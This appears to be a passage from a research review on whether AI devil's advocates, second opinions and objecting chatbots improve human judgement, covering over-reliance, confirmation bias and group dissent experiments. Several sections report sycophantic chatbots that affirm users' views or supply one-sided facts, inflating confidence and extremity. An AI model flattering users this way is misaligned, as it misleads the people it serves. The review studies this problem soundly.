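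Sekwenz and colleagues also changed two things at once, giving the group that saw both sides more arguments and no recommendation. That group may have done better mainly because the interface didn't recommend a wrong answer. Many of the less relevant provisions had only weak or placeholder arguments, which may also have made it easier to narrow the choice. The benefit was largest when the AI's mistake was a plausible near miss, which is hard to notice when the AI confidently makes a single suggestion.

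When the AI was right, the extra reading raised the median decision time from 204 seconds with a single suggestion to 236 seconds. People picked the right provision more often, but the explanations they wrote for their reports didn't improve.

### Second opinions

People may rely less on an AI's advice even when the arguments against it are weak or absent. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) showed people a second opinion without any reasons. In their first experiment, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15. Some also saw the judgment of another worker, drawn from people who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews.

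Every kind of second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. Both effects were largest with the workers who agreed least with the AI (standardised difference d = 0.44 for over-reliance and 0.22 for under-reliance). Those workers were poor judges, since someone who agrees with this AI on only 6 of the 20 reviews can be right on at most 11, and random guessing would get 10 right on average.

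Lu and colleagues then looked at individual reviews. When a worker who usually agreed with the AI objected, a typical participant's chance of following the AI fell from about 87% to 67% if the AI was right, and from about 79% to 55% if it was wrong (percentages converted from their regression results). The drops are 20 and 24 points, so people barely distinguished mistaken objections from correct ones. The break-even accuracy, meaning the AI accuracy below which such objections help more than they hurt, is only about 55%.

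A second experiment, with 516 people, repeated the test but told some of them that the second opinion came from another AI, which made no significant difference. Second opinions again reduced reliance on the AI whether the AI was right or wrong, and in two of the four conditions people became significantly less accurate. Telling users that an objection comes from an independent model is unlikely to make them use the objection more wisely, at least on a task like this.

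In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people received advice from three AIs at once. When the AIs disagreed, people were less inclined to follow the majority, but their decisions were not necessarily more accurate.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested disagreement within a single AI. The AI based its overall advice on several kinds of input and was right in 75% of trials. Some participants also saw what it would advise from each kind of input alone, which showed them when the parts conflicted. Over the whole experiment, people rejected about 28% of the correct advice and accepted about 61% of the wrong advice. The most detailed display, which showed the separate advice with explanations, raised the share of appropriate choices from 61.8% to 66.9%, still below the 75% people would have reached by always following the AI. The share rose because people followed the AI more often, and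 they became no better at telling when it was wrong.

### Asking what would happen if a step failed

An interface can prompt people to come up with their own objections instead of supplying them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this with 214 people who reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. GPT-4o had written the plans and drafts in advance, and three of the five plans contained a deliberate mistake: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

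In the "what if" condition, participants chose the most critical step in the plan and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. This resembles a small pre-mortem, although participants imagined the consequences themselves. In the "assumptions" condition, they picked a step and identified what the AI had taken for granted, with multiple-choice suggestions written by GPT-4o. A third group did both exercises, and a control group did neither. Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers counted them as over-reliant if they accepted work that contained a mistake.

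The "what if" group had the highest over-reliance and the "assumptions" group had the lowest. These two groups differed significantly (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that a "what if" question is enough to make people better at catching mistakes, though it doesn't show that imagining failure made them worse.

The design of the question may explain part of this. Someone who thinks about an existing step failing won't necessarily notice that another step is missing, and someone who has to choose the most critical step has little reason to look at the irrelevant ones. In separate interviews with 12 people, many used the "what if" question as a prompt to recheck the plan and didn't trace what would follow from a failure. One said it "interrupted my thought process". The "assumptions" question gave people more to work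 with, because it showed them a particular step and some possible answers.

The "assumptions" group had the highest raw accuracy scores, but it ranked last in a second analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, with significantly lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent, but the adjusted one also reverses which tasks were easier, so they may have coded accurate answers as inaccurate in that model. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the advantage of asking about assumptions is a promising idea to test again.

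### Aiming objections at likely mistakes

A general warning is the easiest way to make people more sceptical, so it is a useful comparison when judging the effect of objections. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o on difficult law school admission questions and guessing how many beans were in a jar. Some saw a reminder to verify the advice, some saw the model's least certain words highlighted, some saw reasoning that did not state the answer, and others saw the ordinary advice.

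These measures mostly reduced reliance on good advice along with bad. The exception was the plain reminder, which helped people rely on advice more appropriately for the admission questions but not for the bean counts. On the admission questions, people were right 36.0% of the time on their own and 46.1% after seeing advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice when one of them was right.

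*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of studies of how people respond to AI errors, found that general warnings that AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, giving medical students such a warning about ChatGPT did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where an AI tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence is still thin. In another experiment, such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task.

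Targeting matters because the break-even formula depends on the AI's accuracy in the cases where an objection appears, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. An AI might be right 90% of the time overall but only 55% of the time when it reports low confidence. Objections that would do more harm than good if shown with all its advice could do more good than harm if shown only in those low-confidence cases. Ma and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the AI makes recommendations when it is confident and switches to analysing the options when it isn't, but they haven't tested it.

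In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, with 336 people, participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for it. Among everyone who had this option, over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose, as before. But people who asked at least once relied less on wrong advice than comparable people in the control group, without rejecting more right advice. This happened only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This evidence is also weaker than the main comparisons, because people who choose to ask may differ from those who don't.

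The objector can be selective too. Suppose a critic model objects to a share d of the AI's wrong recommendations (its detection rate) and to a share f of the right ones (false alarms). Suppose also that readers would otherwise follow the AI, and that they heed good and bad objections equally often, as Lu's participants nearly did. If they heed a share h of them, then x = d × h and y = f × h. The h cancels out, and the break-even accuracy becomes:

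d ÷ (d + f)

A devil's advocate that objects to every recommendation helps only if the AI is right less than half the time. One that objects to 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones breaks even when the AI is right about 92% of the time. Making its objections more persuasive, equally for right and wrong recommendations, would increase the benefit below that accuracy and the harm above it, but wouldn't change the break-even point.

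## Effects on confirmation bias and other errors of judgement

A person can reject bad advice from an AI and still be just as attached to her own opinion. If the pump engineer already believes her pump is safe, an objector has to get her to treat the three unexplained stops as evidence against that belief. To test whether a language model can do that, researchers need to observe how people who already hold a view gather or weigh evidence about it.

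Two recent experiments measure confirmation bias in this strict sense, one in how people test a hunch and the other in how one-sidedly they argue for a decision. Many more measure only whether people change their beliefs after a chatbot argues with them. This is a looser test, because people may change their minds by weighing the evidence or just by deferring to the chatbot. A large trial by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, concerns other errors, such as spending more on a failing project because of the money already spent.

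### Testing a hunch

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind them by proposing other triples. People who guessed "even numbers going up by two" mostly tried triples that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12. The real rule was any three increasing numbers, so these triples always passed and seemed to confirm a guess that was too narrow.

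Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supply the triples instead. The rule this time was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, 557 people saw a triple, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Different groups got chatbots with different instructions:

| Triples the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
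|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on choosing triples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions on choosing triples, did about as badly as the one meant to confirm. People who used it became more confident, although 94% of their final guesses were wrong.

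Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly well. Such a person updates her belief in a rule h after seeing an example d by Bayes' theorem:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Suppose a user is trying to work out the rule behind some number triples, and thinks "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. She guesses the first rule, and the chatbot gives her 8-10-12 because it fits her guess, so the example is not evidence for either rule. But if she assumes that the chatbot picks at random from the triples that fit the true rule, and that 10 triples fit the first rule and 1,000 fit the second, 8-10-12 is 100 times as likely under the first rule, and her belief in it rises from 50% to 99%. Telling her to be more open-minded wouldn't help, because the bias is in the choice of examples.

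The contradicting chatbot, which is the most relevant to anyone building a devil's advocate, beat the ordinary chatbot (p = 0.043, one-sided). However, its lead over the confirming chatbot could be chance, and random examples did about twice as well as it did. One likely reason is that an example chosen to refute one guess can still fit a similar wrong guess. The triple 2-8-14 refutes "going up by two" but fits "going up in equal steps", whereas a random set of even numbers would probably refute both. This is another reason to show a reviewer the whole test log as well as the objections. The advantage of random examples may be somewhat inflated, though, because 16.1% of the group that saw them never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

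### A model as a final check

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) measured myside bias in participants' writing. The 393 participants acted as city council members and decided whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused, in exchange for an end to lawsuits. They had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, and wrote an essay explaining their decision. Some had 10 minutes, which pilot participants had found rushed, and others had 30.

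Within each time limit, Zhi and colleagues randomly gave people access to GPT-4o for the first third of the time, throughout, for the last third, or not at all. The myside bias score was the difference between the number of valid arguments for the offer and the number against it, so an essay with five arguments against and none for would score 5. If every argument falls on one side or the other, the average number on the weaker side is half of what remains after subtracting the score from the total, which gives the last column here:

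| Time | Access to the model | Valid arguments | Myside bias score | Arguments on the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | First third | 4.56 | 3.79 | 0.4 |
| 30 min | Throughout | 4.42 | 3.34 | 0.5 |
| 30 min | Last third | 5.25 | 3.42 | 0.9 |
| 30 min | None | 5.12 | 4.41 | 0.4 |
| 10 min | First third | 3.72 | 3.13 | 0.3 |
| 10 min | Throughout | 3.26 | 2.63 | 0.3 |
| 10 min | Last third | 2.58 | 2.03 | 0.3 |
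| 10 min | None | 3.03 | 2.49 | 0.3 |

When people had 30 minutes, those who got the model late showed significantly less myside bias than those who never had it (p < 0.05), and they made about as many arguments. Continuous access also lowered the bias score significantly, but those essays had fewer arguments overall, and Zhi and colleagues doubt that the essays were more balanced. When people had 10 minutes, late access produced the lowest bias score of all, but only because people wrote so little. The number of arguments on the weaker side hardly varied.

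Zhi and colleagues suggest that people used late access as a final check for perspectives they had overlooked. They compared the draft of each essay from just before the model became available with the final version. Of the 48 people with late access and enough time, 15 reduced their myside bias between the two versions. Eight of them had argued only against the city accepting the offer, and they added an average of 2.22 arguments for accepting it that also appeared in the model's answers. One had asked only whether the city should accept or reject the offer, and the model replied with pros and cons.

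The other 33 people didn't become more balanced, and people with late access to GPT-4o most often used it to seek reassurance about arguments they had already made. Nobody had instructed GPT-4o to object, and a model instructed to do so might help more people become balanced. But the participants had no stake in the fictional town, and adding a paragraph on the other side is easier than giving up a view one has defended for years. The score also doesn't measure whether the extra arguments affected anyone's decision.

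### Sunk costs, outcomes and decoys

In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) gave 3,793 British and American adults a series of short decisions to make. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares four groups. One had no AI, and another could ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice. A "plain advice" group had to send the model at least one message before answering. A "reflective" group also had to do this, but BIT instructed their model to ask questions, such as "What if you looked at this from the opposite perspective?", instead of giving answers.

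None of the tasks tested confirmation bias. In the sunk-cost task, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned of a better, free room at a library. BIT measured how many more people kept the hotel when they had paid $300 than when they had paid a $30 deposit. In the outcome-bias task, a taxi driver got stuck after choosing the route that was more often on time, and BIT measured how much this bad trip pushed people towards the worse route. The decoy task offered a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one with print and online access. Half the people also saw a decoy, print alone for the same high price, and BIT measured how far this reduced the share who chose the cheap option.

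| Size of the bias, in percentage points | No AI | Advice on request | Plain advice | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Decoy | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

Plain AI advice roughly halved the sunk-cost effect and cut outcome bias by two-thirds. It also nearly eliminated anchoring in a question about the number of babies born in the US each day. Replacing a random anchor of 100 with one of 50,000 raised the median estimate by about 24,000 without AI, but by only about 2,000 with plain advice. The reflective version had no significant effect on any of these three biases. It did better on a moral dilemma, where people were more consistent in judging two similar ways of sacrificing one person to save five.

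Plain advice made the decoy effect worse, and BIT's own tests of the model suggest why. With all three subscriptions on offer, Gemini could correctly explain that the decoy pushes people towards the expensive bundle, and then recommend the bundle as the most logical choice. A model acting as devil's advocate can likewise name a bias accurately and still give advice that depends on it.

BIT then removed the AI and gave everyone two new decisions, about gym classes and a cinema ticket, to test for decoy and sunk-cost effects again. The groups did not differ significantly. So the plain-advice group had probably followed good answers without learning to spot the errors, and people would need to consult the model every time to get the benefit.

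Unequal drop-out makes all these comparisons less reliable. The control group had a 94% completion rate, against 83% for advice on request, 70% for plain advice and 65% for the reflective version, probably because waiting for the model made the survey longer. Suppose 40 of every 100 people are prone to a bias, and 20 of them quit the reflective version along with 15 of the others. The share prone to the bias then falls from 40% to 31% (20 of the 65 who finish), even though nobody has become less biased. BIT found that people who finished differed from those who left, for example in age and income. It also recalculated the results under worst-case assumptions about those who left, and found that some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse. The comparison between plain advice and the reflective version is more reliable, because those groups lost similar shares of people.

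### Changes in belief

Chatbots can change strongly held beliefs, at least when they have good evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued against it. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people and GPT-4, belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6. In the second, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, it fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who chatted about something unrelated. A single tailored message had most of the effect of a full conversation, lowering belief by 11.8 points.

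The first experiment also varied the conversation to find out which parts mattered. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the model was told to inform rather than persuade, but by only 3.8 when it had to persuade without facts or reasoning. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, nor did presenting the exchange as a debate. That is encouraging for automated devil's advocates, since Nemeth found that people engage less with an objector who is playing a role. But Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the whole effect, so announcing the AI's role could still moderately reduce its influence.

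Language models are less persuasive to people who have been warned that the model is biased against their party. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 argue with 2,144 Americans about economic claims that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Agreement with the claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read a strong warning of bias against their party, it fell by 0.86, a 28% smaller change. These people wrote more and argued back more, which suggests that they were defending their side rather than ignoring the model.

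Disagreement alone may not change views on policy. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,983 Americans in which GPT-4.1 posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue the participant had chosen. After up to four exchanges, the groups did not differ in how extreme their positions were. Their feelings about the two parties did shift, but nearly all of those differences had disappeared in a follow-up at least four weeks later. These results may differ from Costello's because Costello's model had evidence against a factual claim, while Kim's mostly offered another opinion.

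It might also matter whether people talk to a model or to each other. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), conversations between 4,088 Americans and language models did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, although earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss policy with one another, had narrowed it. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people did both, first preparing with a chatbot and then discussing the topic with another person. Those whose chatbot had opposed them changed their opinions more than those whose chatbot had agreed with them or presented both sides. The groups were small, so the study needs repeating.

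Most of the beliefs in the experiments by Costello and by DiGiuseppe were wrong, so almost any movement away from them counted as an improvement. A devil's advocate also has to argue against sound plans, where a change of belief may not be an improvement. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite other research in which models successfully promoted conspiracy theories.

### Models that echo the user

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. Chatbots that affirmed people's views made their attitudes more extreme, and chatbots that challenged them made their attitudes more moderate. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the third experiment, in which some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's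 view and others only validated or disagreed with it. One-sided facts did most to make attitudes more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Removing the compliments from a sycophantic model would therefore leave the one-sided facts, which are more harmful.

These chatbots were instructed to affirm or challenge users. Ordinary chatbots may behave differently, as *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found in a study of 1,510 Americans. Each participant faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much to invest or how to share money with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, in some cases chatted for a few minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and then decided.

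The chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. Yet the gap between the choices of people who had leaned opposite ways shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the gap would grow. A more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less but didn't widen it compared with no chat.

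Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even an agreeable answer contains useful information and considerations that the user had missed. This may also be why their result differs from that of Batista and Griffiths, whose chatbot supplied one triple per round. A single triple either confirms the guess or doesn't, whereas a few paragraphs about an investment can include a contrary point. The amount of evidence an agreeable model leaves out probably matters more than how agreeable it sounds.

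### Confidence

People can become more confident even as they move away from their first view. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence in their decisions by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer and 0.12 on matters of preference. Accuracy on the tasks with a right answer rose by 0.12, so some of that extra confidence was justified.

Rathje and colleagues found that affirming chatbots made people more certain of their political attitudes and challenging ones made them less certain. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one of their experiments, described in a 2025 preprint, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Those whose AI affirmed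 them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those whose AI was designed not to be sycophantic. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, this comparison doesn't show whether people would have been better off with no AI.

Lowering people's confidence is useful only if it mainly affects mistaken beliefs. Among people who never found the rule in Batista and Griffiths's study, the contradicting chatbot lowered confidence by 15.8 points, less than the 20.6-point average for everyone who used it. So people who had found the right rule seem to have lost more confidence than people who hadn't. Doubt did not clearly improve accuracy in Recchia and colleagues' study either, where people read a case for each answer.

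### Looking for more evidence

Researchers know least about whether objections make people look for evidence against their own views. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) summarises older research on search tools built on language models, which found that people could still expose themselves selectively to information when the model was designed to be neutral. Zhi and colleagues recorded which documents people opened. Given 30 minutes, people who had the model throughout opened an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for those without it. The model had all seven documents, so people with the model could ask about one without opening it, but they also remembered less of what the documents contained.

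Other experiments tested whether people would choose to face opposition. Rathje's participants consistently preferred affirming chatbots to disagreeable ones, and saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased and the affirming ones as unbiased. Song's participants also trusted the opposing chatbot less. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so their appetite for agreement had some limit. But the ordinary one was already agreeable, so this doesn't mean people would choose a critic.

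A warning about bias can make people even less willing to have AI challenge their opinions. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked participants whether they would use AI again to challenge their political and economic opinions. Those who had read the strong warning were less willing (d = −0.20), even though the model had argued with all participants under the same instructions.

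## A model as dissenter in group discussion

Someone talking to a chatbot can change her mind without anyone noticing, but in a meeting she has to disagree with her colleagues to their faces, and some of them may decide her pay. Suppose three senior managers want to release an infusion pump, and only a junior engineer has read about the three times it stopped without explanation. Even managers who aren't especially biased can get this wrong if they agree with each other quickly, before she decides that an objection is worth the trouble. Psychologists call it compliance when people go along with a group in public but disagree in private.

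A devil's advocate in a group is there to supply arguments that nobody has thought of and to make it easier for people to voice the ones they already have. A language model has no standing in the group to lose by dissenting, but it is only playing a role, as Nemeth's assigned advocates were.

### Four advocates and a biased AI

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as dissenters with 350 people in 120 groups. Each group started with three members, but some lost one during the study. The groups read short profiles of eight real criminal defendants and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw the prediction of an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and voted. Some of the same researchers had earlier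 found that groups over-rely on AI advice more than individuals do.

The researchers deliberately biased RiskComp by leaving Black defendants with fewer than ten adult prior offences out of its training data. They then made such defendants a quarter of the cases in the experiment. RiskComp was right on 37.5% of these unfamiliar cases and 62.5% of the others, or about 56% overall. It was wrong so often that objections could improve decisions even if people heeded them rather indiscriminately. But participants had little reason to suspect this, because RiskComp got 75% of their practice cases right, and none of those cases were of the unfamiliar kind.

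The devil's advocates ran on GPT-3.5 and came in four kinds. Each argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority prediction. Each was also either static, posting only three short criticisms at the start of the discussion, or interactive, continuing to respond. A control set of 24 groups had no advocate.

Whenever a participant posted a message, the software took the interactive advocate through up to three steps:

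1. Classify the intent. The model labelled the message as analysis of the case, a question to the group, or neither. It went on only if the message was analysis.
2. Classify the stance. The model judged whether the writer agreed with the advocate's target, meaning either RiskComp or the majority. If the writer disagreed with the target, the advocate posted nothing.
3. Write a critique. The model received the whole discussion so far and wrote one or two sentences challenging the writer's reasoning.

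In one group with an interactive advocate against RiskComp, participants predicted that a man would reoffend because he had so many prior crimes. The advocate replied that they should also consider his current charge, which was only a misdemeanour. One participant complained that the man had 19 prior crimes and was in his late 30s, with "no time to rethink".

Because of the second step, an advocate against RiskComp challenges people who agree with RiskComp but never people who reject it, even when RiskComp is right. With a more accurate AI, the same rule could easily lead groups to rely on it too little. The three steps also took time, so some replies arrived after the conversation had moved on.

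### A small gain and an unhappy group

Only the interactive advocate against RiskComp significantly raised accuracy compared with having no advocate, by 0.135 standard units (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269, p = 0.047). Chiang and colleagues calculated these units by subtracting the average for all groups that judged a case from each group's result on it, then dividing by the standard deviation. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong decision is at most about 0.5, so the gain was at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly half an extra correct decision in eight cases.

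The result could also be due to chance. The researchers compared four advocates with the control groups on three measures: accuracy, reliance on RiskComp when it was right, and reliance on it when it was wrong. They then repeated these 12 tests separately for familiar and unfamiliar cases. If no advocate had any effect, 12 independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 46% of the time. The tests here aren't fully independent, but a standard correction for just the four accuracy comparisons would still require p to be below 0.0125. The advocates that argued against RiskComp also didn't do significantly better than those that argued against the majority (p = 0.064).

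The gain came mainly from familiar cases (0.122 units, p = 0.069), although RiskComp was wrong more often on unfamiliar ones. Chiang and colleagues suggest this is because they gave GPT-3.5 the defendant's profile and RiskComp's prediction but nothing about how they had trained RiskComp, so it couldn't warn a group that RiskComp hadn't been trained on similar defendants. A devil's advocate given a description of the training data might do better.

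People who had the most successful advocate gave their own performance the lowest ratings of any condition, although their groups wrote about 200 more words than the control groups. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in the control groups. Chiang and colleagues think that constant argument made the groups uncomfortable. The advocate may also have lowered people's opinions of their teammates directly, since it always criticized something a teammate had just written.

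Neither advocate made a significant difference when it challenged the majority. GPT-3.5's arguments may have been too weak to move people who already agreed with each other, or the challenge may have made them less confident and less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate challenged the majority than when it challenged RiskComp. People may also find it easier to abandon an AI's prediction than to admit in front of others that their own was wrong. But the interactive advocate challenged the majority in only 17 groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

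In the chat logs, the advocates were both useful and irritating. One corrected a group that had mistaken a 21-year-old defendant for a juvenile, and some invited particular members to give their opinions without being programmed to. Others repeated themselves until people stopped answering ("Let the devil dance by its own") or kept asking about information that the profiles didn't contain. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably repeat itself less, but it would still be one-sided if it followed the same three steps.

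### One junior and three seniors

Nobody in Chiang's groups outranked anyone else. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) added rank by assigning 96 Korean participants to 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The study used three seniors because earlier research suggests that pressure to conform rises until the majority has about three members and then levels off.

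Each group discussed two business decisions by text chat, one about promoting a team leader and one about hiring a contractor. The instructions told seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove themselves with bold choices, so most juniors wanted a different option from their seniors. Seniors also had some power over the junior's pay. They expected 20,000 won each, while the junior expected 15,000 plus up to 5,000 more if the seniors approved of the junior's contribution. (Everyone received 20,000 in the end.)

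Every group made one decision without AI and the other with GPT-4o in the chat, openly labelled as an AI. About every eight messages, GPT-4o summarised the majority view and posted a gentle counterargument, usually by acknowledging the seniors' point and then asking a question. In half of the groups, the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. Only the junior knew about this channel. Because GPT-4o also kept posting its own objections, the seniors couldn't tell which ones came from the junior.

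Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, had described this system before testing it and expected the private channel to make dissenters feel safer. It had the opposite effect. Psychological safety here means feeling able to disagree without suffering for it, and all the ratings below are juniors' averages on seven-point scales:

| Juniors' ratings | No AI | Counterarguments | Counterarguments and private channel |
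|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised when GPT-4o posted only its own counterarguments. With the private channel, they felt less safe, more marginalised and less satisfied than with no AI. Seniors' ratings hardly differed between the two AI conditions.

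The raw averages are slightly misleading because the "no AI" column covers all 24 juniors, while each of the other columns covers only 12. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had already reported on 12 groups that received only counterarguments. The juniors in those groups have the same average safety score and spread as those in the later paper, so these are almost certainly the same groups. The earlier paper gives their average without AI as 3.67, so their safety score rose slightly with counterarguments, though the rise could be chance. The other 12 juniors must have averaged about 4.83 without AI, so their fall to 3.17 was steeper than it appears in the table.

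The evidence that the private channel increased participation is much weaker. Juniors who had it sent no more messages than before. They typed more, about 709 characters compared with an average of 578 without AI, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The happier atmosphere didn't give juniors much influence either. According to *Voice for the Voiceless*, an earlier draft of the 2026 paper, groups chose the option designed for the seniors in 79.2% of the promotion decisions and 83.3% of the contractor decisions. No group hired the contractor designed to appeal to the junior. The experiment shows that people can enjoy a discussion with a devil's advocate and still do what the majority wanted from the start. Neither decision had a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether more influence for the junior would have led to better choices.

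### Why the private channel backfired

Seniors often paid little attention to GPT-4o. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one told the interviewers. This mattered little when the message was the AI's own counterargument, but when the AI was presenting a junior's opinion as its own, the junior watched three superiors dismiss it. One junior had expected an opinion to get more recognition when it came from the AI, and felt intimidated when it didn't.

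The disguise also made the opinion harder to defend. A junior who wanted to answer a senior's criticism through the AI had to write another private message and wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the group might be discussing something else. Answering openly exposed the junior to the risk that the channel was supposed to remove. Juniors also had to follow the discussion, study the options and decide what to tell the AI, all at once. One junior found the AI's rephrased version too formal. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, calls the result invisibility, because the system hid who wrote the message and the seniors then discounted it as AI-generated.

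These results come from only 12 juniors, who were talking to strangers and had a few dollars at stake. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a protected channel may be worth more to someone who could lose her job by objecting openly. They suggest, but haven't tested, letting the sender edit the rephrased message and choose when the AI posts it, and requiring the group to respond to each objection before voting. The response requirement would also help with the AI's own counterarguments.

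A private channel might work better for the junior engineer who knows about the pump's unexplained stops than it did for these juniors. Their dissent was mostly a preference for a bolder option, which seniors could dismiss. She would be reporting that the log records three unexplained stops. The managers can check this fact, and it matters regardless of who mentions it. But if she is the only person who has read the log, the managers will quickly guess who told the AI.

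### Contrarian teammates

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that AI teammates with a contrarian persona lowered psychological safety and the quality of discussion. In the study, 905 people worked in three-person teams, some entirely human and others with one or two undisclosed AI members. In ten-minute text discussions, the teams ranked survival equipment, discussed an ethical dilemma or wrote something creative. AIs with a supportive persona improved the quality of discussion and left psychological safety unchanged.

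Lee's openly labelled AI did not reduce juniors' sense of safety when it posted only its own counterarguments. The label might explain the difference, because criticism from a machine doesn't mean that a colleague thinks less of you. However, Yan and colleagues found that the personas' effects remained after accounting for how well each person could spot the AIs. This suggests that the difference comes from how the AIs disagreed. Yan and colleagues' contrarian AIs took part throughout the discussion in a challenging style, while Lee's AI waited for about eight messages and began by acknowledging the other side.

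A fair test would give groups the same objections with and without the AI label. Several of Lee's participants thought they might have paid more attention to messages that seemed to come from a person. Designers can't ethically disguise the AI to get that attention. The label may protect the group's atmosphere, but it also gives people an easy reason to ignore the objection.

### Objections on behalf of absent people

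Some of the people with the strongest objections to a plan are never in the meeting. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) had an AI agent speak for such people. The 45 participants were design students who worked alone, so the study provides little evidence about group pressure. Each student drafted ideas for a city website where residents report problems such as potholes, completed one of three exercises, and then revised the draft.

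A third of the students simply reflected on their work. Another third read written prompts for thinking through conflicts between the people the website would affect. The rest used an agent running on GPT-4.1. The written prompts were based on the agent's instructions. The agent posted four objections, each from the viewpoint of a group such as city staff or older residents, and then four more after the student responded. The researchers made its tone adversarial.

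| Average per student | Reflection | Written prompts | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (out of 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |

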